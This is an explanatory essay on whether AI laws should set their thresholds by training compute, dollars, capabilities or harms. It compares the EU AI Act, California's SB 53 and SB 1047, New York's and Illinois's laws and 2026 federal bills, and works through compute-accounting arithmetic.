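# Which unit should AI regulation count in: compute, dollars, capabilities or harms

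## What AI laws count now

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence apply to a small share of AI models, so each law needs a measurement to identify them. In laws passed by December 2026, the main measurement is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while a model learns from data. Lawmakers count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and then use a company's revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

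Besides compute and money, a law can count capabilities, meaning what a model can do when tested, or harms, meaning the damage that AI systems cause in use. These four quantities need not rise together. A small company might train a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, while a rich one spends heavily on a model that does nothing alarming. The quantity legislators pick therefore affects which developers the law covers.

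Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable in existence. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) finds no single definition of the term, but two competing approaches. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, defines a frontier model relative to others, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all those that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. That standard rises as models improve, with no need for amendment, but it contains no figure against which a company could check its plans. Legislators have mostly written a threshold in computing operations into statute instead.

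### Unit, threshold, coverage and duty

A rule of this kind has four parts, and people debating AI law often confuse them. The unit is the quantity the rule measures. The threshold is the value of that quantity above which the rule applies. Coverage is the set of people or companies the rule then applies to, and the duty is what they must do.

A sign bars vehicles above 7.5 tonnes from a bridge. Its unit is weight in tonnes, its threshold is 7.5, it covers drivers, and their duty is to keep off the bridge. An engineer who thinks damage to bridges depends on load per axle would object to the unit. One who thinks the bridge could hold ten tonnes would object only to the threshold. A driver who thinks the haulage company should answer for overloaded lorries would object only to the coverage. In AI policy, people tend to express all three objections as "the threshold is wrong", though each requires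 a different change to the rule.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts integer or floating-point operations and sets its threshold at 10^26. It covers any "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a foundation model with more computing power than that. (A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks.) The definition includes computing power that a developer "intends to use", so a company can come under the Act before its model exists.

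Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, listing details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

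SB 53 also sets a threshold in dollars. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and review the framework every year. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

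SB 53 uses all four units, but only compute and revenue decide who is covered. The framework must describe the thresholds a company uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company sets those thresholds itself. The Act defines catastrophic risk by harm, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations would owe a transparency report even if the model did badly on every test of weapons knowledge, while one whose only model took 9 × 10^25 would owe nothing under the Act even if it did alarmingly well on such a test.

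### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up the training text. With N for parameters and D for tokens, the usual estimate for a language model is:

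Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to learn from the error, which takes about four more: two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to work out how the parameter should change.

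Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The 13% increase in text changes the model's legal position, though nobody would expect it to make the model much more dangerous. Any threshold in any unit separates similar cases in this way, so the example counts against sharp lines in general more than against compute.

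By the same arithmetic, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the 10^23 FLOP threshold after about 167 billion tokens, the 10^25 threshold after about 16.7 trillion, and the 10^26 threshold after about 167 trillion. Developers who train at the highest of these levels usually enlarge the model as well as the data. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after 16.7 trillion tokens.

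The formula is an approximation that leaves out the arithmetic a model uses to relate the tokens of a passage to each other. This arithmetic grows with the length of the passage. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models, N should be the number of parameters used per token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token takes about as much compute to train as the 100-billion-parameter model in the example.

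California counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) and other material modifications. A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations in its original run therefore crosses the state's threshold after another 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The rules on measuring compute have to settle what else belongs in the total.

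### The lines in Europe and three American states

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which it describes as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to Rijo, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of crossing that threshold. Compute therefore serves as a measurable proxy for capability, and the developer may contest the presumption.

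The EU uses a threshold a hundred times lower to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, images or video.

The American state laws, by contrast, define a frontier model by compute. In California, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model whatever its abilities. New York's amended RAISE Act, signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's 10^26 threshold and 500-million-dollar revenue test, Rijo reports. Illinois followed with SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares a federal draft with the state laws, finds that the states share the 10^26 definition and apply a revenue test only to "large" developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating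 the Frontier* (2026) groups the duties in all three states under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

| Rule | Compute line | Money line | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate text, images or video (2025 guidelines) | None | The Act's basic duties for general-purpose models |
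| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | Notification within two weeks; the Act's extra duties for systemic risk |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year, for the fuller duties | All frontier developers: transparency reports and incident reports. Large ones: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
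| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations | A revenue test for large developers | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting |

California's compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times the EU's. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. They came from 12 developers, and the first was OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Far fewer models were above 10^26. Because the count is a year and a half old and omits undisclosed models, it is a better guide to how the two thresholds compare than to how many models each covers today.

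The numbers in SB 53 do not fully settle which companies should be covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing the law, lists that question among the design choices California still has to make. The legislature's own findings in SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

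### Where the American numbers came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. It required companies to report to the federal government on models whose training took more than that. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, on the view that even a fairly small model could be dangerous if its subject was biology. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remained in use.

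California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, combined compute with money in a way that no current state law does. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), preserved in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

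A model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, so the stricter one determined coverage, and the price of computing determined which was stricter. The two thresholds are equivalent when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If a dollar bought twice as many, a run of 10^26 operations would cost only 50 million dollars, and coverage would effectively begin at 2 × 10^26. Cheaper computing would therefore have raised the effective threshold each year, while the compute figure in the statute stayed the same.

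From 2027 a state agency could have reset the bill's compute threshold, whereas the 100 million dollar threshold could change only with inflation or by a new act. To reassure critics, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed in its analysis that the bill would affect only models costing more than 100 million dollars in computing power to train, and that only the legislature could alter that amount.

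(SB 1047 also contains a number that readers easily mistake for a training threshold. It defines a computing cluster by a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which is a speed. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model covered.)

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's compute threshold but replaced its threshold for the cost of training a model with one for a company's revenue. This is a step towards entity-based regulation, in which a rule applies to a firm because of its size or spending, regardless of what any one of its models is like. According to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during drafting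 to meet opponents' concerns. The same round of changes removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a key definition by regulation.

A federal proposal from autumn 2025 also uses the inherited figure of 10^26 operations to define an "advanced artificial intelligence system," according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The federal bills of 2026

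By the end of 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The FRONTIER Act has the longest drafting history, and its unit changed from draft to draft. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue. A company with less would have had no duties, however large its model.

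Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on 23 July and dropped the general revenue floor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds two higher tiers based on both revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, with affiliates included. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

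Each higher tier adds duties. Under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large one would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department. A very large one would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a model by a frontier developer in any tier after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Compute makes a developer subject to such an order, but a finding about harm triggers it.

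A test of revenue alone would miss a laboratory with ample funds and little to sell. The July text only partly closes that gap. It covers companies with modest sales and heavy spending, but because a company must pass both tests, a laboratory that spent 5 billion dollars in three years and earned nothing would still fall outside the large tier.

The same model can bring different duties under different laws. A hypothetical company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue was $300 million last year and $600 million over three years, and it spent $4 billion on AI development in those three years. European Union law presumes that its model carries systemic risk. In California, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish a transparency report but doesn't need a safety framework. The July FRONTIER Act would class it as large and require a framework,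 a yearly audit and registration.

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Two more proposals followed at the start of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme of evaluations for advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI.

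Hashim and colleagues compare the powers and duties in the three bills but don't give a coverage threshold for any of them. The threshold would matter a great deal for MONITOR, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. If a transparency law such as SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has some extra paperwork, but under a licensing law the same mistake delays a product. Failing to cover a dangerous model is also more serious under a licensing law, because the model escapes the approval process altogether. A rough unit may therefore be good enough for SB 53 but not for MONITOR.

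SAFE AI would write units of measurement into companies' duties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including internal deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs to developing frontier models. To enforce a limit on capability growth, officials would need a measure of capability that is comparable across models. None of the three state laws uses such a measure to decide who is covered.

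### What supporters want from each unit

Those who favour training compute want a number that a company can work out before training begins and that officials can check without judging what the model can do. Those who favour counting money think duties should fall on the organisations that can afford to build the most powerful systems and pay for precautions, whichever model they are training. Those who favour capabilities want the law to depend on what makes a model dangerous, however little it cost to build. Those who favour harms want duties to be based on injuries and near misses that have happened, rather than on forecasts about which models might cause them.

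## The case for counting training compute

A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so a company plans it carefully and can estimate the compute before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists this among six reasons to prefer compute as a starting point. An estimate made that early lets a law impose duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft, before test results are available or anyone has been injured.

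Compute is also a physical quantity. Chips carry out every operation, and whoever owns the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

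Chips run below their top speed in real training, so these records set a ceiling on the total. A cloud company that rents out 10,000 A100s for four weeks knows that its customer can't have performed more than about 7.5 × 10^24 such operations. It knows this without seeing the model, its design or its data, whereas someone checking a claim about capabilities may need access to all three. Proving that a customer went over 10^25 is harder, because the company would have to know how busy the chips were and whether the customer had rented more elsewhere.

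Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game. A company could stay below a test-score threshold by making its model do badly on the test without making it much less able. To stay below a compute threshold, it would have to train a smaller model or use less text, and with the same methods either choice gives a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler see that as ordinary progress rather than evasion.

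The most disputed part of the case is the claim that capability rises with compute. This claim rests on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, which is the amount of error in its predictions. More compute lowers the loss quite smoothly. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, though less smoothly. A more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it, or if many people rely on it and it fails.

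Compute is correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the imperfections compound. In a simple linear model where each quantity depends only on the one before it, three correlations of 0.8 leave a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, between compute and risk. (The 0.8 is only illustrative, as nobody has measured all three links.) Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

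In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Institute for Law and AI argues for compute thresholds on the grounds that abilities can appear suddenly as training compute grows, so the largest models deserve attention before anyone has seen them do something dangerous. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers reply that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The institute answers that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about, such as whether the answer to a sum is right.

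Finally, compute tracks cost, so a high enough threshold spares universities and small companies without any need to define "small". Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost $3.5 million in about two years.

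### A filter for closer scrutiny

Because compute is a crude proxy, both papers propose using it only to choose which models officials and developers examine more closely. Heim and Koessler reason that units that are easy to measure, like compute, are poor guides to risk, while better guides are hard to measure. A rule based on a poor guide should therefore impose cheap and reversible duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Expensive or final decisions, such as what safeguards a model must have, should wait for the test results. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

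Other areas of law already work this way. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. Officials use the threshold to decide which platforms to examine, without assuming that a platform becomes dangerous when it reaches that size.

On this view, most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. The Institute for Law and AI sees one other use for training compute, in court, where a judge might treat it as evidence of whether the developer should have foreseen a harm.

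If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the tests that follow will clear it, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold won't be tested at all. The case for the threshold therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI news site Transformer the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, makes this assumption explicit. It proposes setting the threshold just above the compute of existing models, testing any model that crosses it, and raising it again if the tests find nothing alarming.

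Heim and Koessler are less sure which way a threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Evidence that models above the threshold are harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would an influx of small companies that can now afford to cross it.

### What belongs in the total

Chips perform a definite number of operations, but someone has to decide which ones count toward a particular model. The Institute for Law and AI finds no agreed standard for this. Most published estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of text.

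Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute matters little, because training runs were growing about fourfold a year. If a company's models grow that fast, a rule that changes the total by 20% shifts the date they cross a threshold by about seven weeks. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry more about companies that want to stay below the threshold, which could move much of their work into whatever a loose rule leaves out.

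The model from the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its final training run takes 9 × 10^24 operations, 10% below Europe's threshold of 10^25.

Suppose the developer had already abandoned a first attempt after 2 trillion tokens, having used 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 guidance, as Casper and colleagues describe it, would leave those operations out of the total. Casper and colleagues would include them, because developers often train several versions and keep the best, and the rejected versions help them find it. That reasoning is weaker for a run that a hardware fault ruined in its first week, which taught the developer very little.

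Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model only predicts and doesn't learn. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens, that adds 8 × 10^23 operations. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, counts computation across all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

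Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but they point out that a developer can instead pay people to write training text, which is expensive but uses no compute. They therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, and the law would cover a model that crosses either one. SB 1047 required a model to cross both, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying below one of them.

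Unlike the EU, Heim and Koessler would leave out the compute used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after pre-training. Their reasons are that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute and that fine-tuning usually adds little to the total. It typically adds about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they know of apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so having to recount the compute and perhaps retest the model each time would be a heavy burden.

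They concede, however, that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They propose running the capability tests on the improved model, but this works only for models that the compute filter has already selected. The assumption that later training uses little compute also dates from 2024. Transformer's article already suggested counting reinforcement learning, and perhaps inference compute, if developers came to rely on them more.

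Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise a company just below a threshold would have a reason to skimp on safety. Since developers would be tempted to label ordinary improvements as safety work, each exemption would need a justification that an auditor could check.

The largest amounts of compute in question come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, and it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, four times the student's final run. Casper and colleagues want to count the teacher's training. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the training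 of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that V3 had learned from.

If the teacher's training compute counts toward each student's total, a company that trained one large model and distilled it into five small ones would count the large run six times, and all five students would cross the threshold however limited they were. Casper and colleagues don't settle how to treat closely related models, but they suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead.

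Number precision matters mostly to whoever checks the count. A chip can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and it usually works faster with fewer bits. Heim and Koessler, like California's law, count integer and floating-point operations alike, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. Precision doesn't change the 6 × N × D estimate, but it does change the ceiling a cloud company works out from its rental records, because the same chip might perform twice as many operations in an hour at 8 bits as at 16.

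The hardware may also do more arithmetic than the formula assumes. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, which would raise the example from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The Forum would exclude these recomputations, which Casper and colleagues see as a loophole. The Forum has the better argument if the aim is to track capability, since repeating a calculation doesn't make a model more capable. But the count that includes recomputations is the one an outsider can compare with hardware records.

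When one firm builds on another's model, regulators have to decide whether to count the original model's compute. Suppose a startup downloads a free, open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own. A cumulative count would be about twice California's threshold. Casper and colleagues would count only what the startup added, a fiftieth of the threshold, because the open model is already available to everyone and its full history may be impossible to trace. They would also count the compute behind anything a developer buys, including answers from another company's closed model, using estimates where the seller doesn't disclose the figure.

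Under their exemption, a company could openly release its own half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute used to train it. To prevent this, they suggest still counting the compute for anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

### One model under several rules

The table adds up the compute in the example, with fine-tuning at 4% of the final run. It leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, which would far exceed everything else.

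| Work by the developer | Operations (× 10^24) | Running total (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.36 | 9.36 |
| Writing synthetic data | 0.80 | 10.16 |
| Abandoned first attempt | 1.20 | 11.36 |
| Recomputation in the final run | 3.00 | 14.36 |

The model's compute total depends on which counting rule is used, although the model and the danger it poses stay the same. Heim and Koessler would count only the first line, which would keep the model below 10^25. Recital 111 counts the first three lines, which puts the model just above 10^25, so the developer would have to notify the European authorities. Casper and colleagues would count every line, except any fine-tuning that served only to reduce risk. The Forum's advice excludes the last two lines, and its principle of counting only end-to-end training seems to exclude the synthetic data as well,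 which would leave the model at 9.36 × 10^24 at most.

Casper and colleagues accept that any rule will leave some grey areas, such as basic research that feeds into several models. They would therefore require an itemised report, like a company's financial accounts, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. Officials who received the table above could see how close the model was to the threshold and why, even if the law counted only the first line.

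### Who bears the burden at 10^25

In 2026 the debate in Washington turned to which companies a compute threshold would apply to. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal aimed mainly at the federal government. It would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and submit to review by an independent evaluator.

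The compute figure is a tenth of California's. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded on X by asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

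Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appealed to the federal government again in a letter in late November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) places the letter among proposals that have been poorly received outside the company. Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the leading models are trained with about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that small firms and independent developers would face costs that richer rivals could absorb more easily.

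Sacks has a point about compute alone. GPT-4 passed 10^25 in March 2023, and at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices the computing for such a run costs about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. But the June framework also considers company size. A startup with $60 million in revenue, a research budget of $300 million and a model at 3 × 10^25 would be too small to have duties under it, and cheaper computing wouldn't change that.

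It is less certain whether the draft bill has the same protection. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. That suggests the bill also has a company-size condition, but Cimino didn't give one, and he added that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants in law.

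Other critics focused on different parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to the draft's lack of standards for evaluators, the obstacles to blocking a dangerous model and the limits on state law. Sacks's warning about small developers is wrong for now unless Anthropic left the size condition out of the text, in which case adding a sentence would fix the problem without changing the unit.

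Part of the disagreement is over whether "startup" means a young company or a small one. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, had earlier told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED answered that competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars, so a handful of promising startups might well reach thresholds of that size. Anthropic has also raised its suggested figure. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave as examples about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

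Transformer's article offers a broader defence of compute, though it predates the quarrel by two years. It argues that measuring dangerous abilities directly, without a threshold, would require testing every new model, and that the expense would ruin many startups. A compute threshold limits the testing to a few companies that can pay for it. But the article assumes that the threshold rises over time, so its argument supports Sacks's objection to a fixed threshold of 10^25 as much as Anthropic's objection to having no threshold.

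Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties call for a more exclusive threshold supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's framework sets stricter duties than California's law but a lower compute threshold, so it has to rely mainly on its company-size condition to exclude companies. Once every large AI company trains models above 10^25 operations, the compute threshold will exclude no company that the size condition doesn't already exclude.

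### Counting a whole company's compute

These disputes all concern the compute behind a single model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose counting everything a company's chips do and publishing the share that goes to making AI more capable. They also have a different aim, which is to let outsiders verify that a company has slowed its capabilities research if it promises to or a law requires it.

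The company would keep a database of all its computing work, measured in GPU-hours, the hours its AI chips run. Each entry would record details such as who ran the job, the type of chip and, for research, the code and data used. The company would convert hours on different chips to a common scale, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sort the work into categories. Research that makes AI at all more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer.

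About every two weeks, the company would publish the shares, its methods and an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work, so that readers could judge the sorting. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California already requires, until there is a channel with stronger penalties for false statements.

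In one illustration, a company that hasn't slowed down spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% both serves customers and produces training data, so 66% in total contributes to capabilities. After a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

This scheme avoids most of the accounting puzzles. The company's total includes failed runs, synthetic data, teacher models and small experiments, so nobody has to assign them to a particular model. The scheme also produces a figure that officials could track every two weeks, unlike the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 proposal, in which a company's total yearly spending on AI research or compute might trigger regulation.

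In exchange, the company has to sort its research by purpose, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. They also list ways to cheat, such as mislabelling research or running it on outside chips that the company doesn't report. They think the basic method would fail against a company determined to mislead, but that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then.

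A share can also fall without any cut in research. A company might have 100,000 chips, with 66,000 of them doing capabilities research. If it buys 230,000 more and uses them all to serve customers, the share drops from 66% to 20%, as in the illustration of a slowdown, even though the same 66,000 chips are still doing capabilities research. Officials would need the company's total GPU-hours as well as the percentages to tell a slowdown from an expansion.

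## The case for counting money: training cost, research spending and revenue

A law could use any of three dollar figures to decide whether it covers an AI company. The cost of a training run applies to one model and is a proxy for the compute used to train it. Yearly spending on AI research and development includes everything a company spends to improve its models, including staff, failed experiments and unreleased models. Revenue mainly shows whether the company can afford auditors and safety staff.

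Anyone who wants to regulate "big AI companies" has to choose a measure of size, because a company can be large by spending and small by revenue. A hypothetical laboratory spends $150 million on its largest training run and $2 billion a year on AI research, and earns $90 million from subscriptions. It would exceed the $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 but fall short of the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53.

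### Converting dollars into operations

A law that counts training cost is counting compute indirectly, at an exchange rate that keeps changing. The rate depends on the price of an hour on a chip and on how many operations the chip completes in that hour:

Operations bought = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × operations per second

At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. That costs about $139 million at $2 an hour and $69 million at $1 an hour. Both prices are illustrative, though the lower total is close to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated at 2024 prices. A $100 million threshold would cover this run only at the higher price.

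A budget of $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations when chip time costs $2 an hour and 1.44 × 10^26 when it costs $1. If chip prices halve, a threshold set in dollars therefore corresponds to twice as much compute, without anyone amending the law.

A cost threshold also applies to less efficient developers after less computation, which is hard to justify on grounds of safety. A developer whose software runs the same chips at only 3 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 93 million chip-hours for the run, which would cost $185 million at $2 an hour. It would cross the $100 million line after 5.4 × 10^25 operations, while its more efficient rival could go on to 7.2 × 10^25.

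A cost threshold also has to specify whose price to use, since one company may rent chips by the hour, another may have a long contract at a discount, and a third may own its data centre. SB 1047 used average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to AGORA's copy of the text. This stops a company from escaping the law by getting a discount on chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists monetary cost among the measures that are difficult to calibrate across developers. A market average removes part of the difficulty, but the developer still has to choose which chips and which kinds of contract to include.

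SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year using California's consumer price index, but that wouldn't have kept the threshold at the same amount of compute. Suppose consumer prices rise by 3% a year while the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the rate that Heim and Koessler cite. After 2.1 years, the $100 million threshold would have risen to about $106 million, and the compute it buys from 7.2 × 10^25 operations to 1.5 × 10^26. Keeping the original amount of compute would have required lowering the threshold to $50 million. A consumer price index follows what households buy, such as food and rent, so it can rise while computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could index the threshold to chip prices instead, but that would make it a compute threshold written in dollars.

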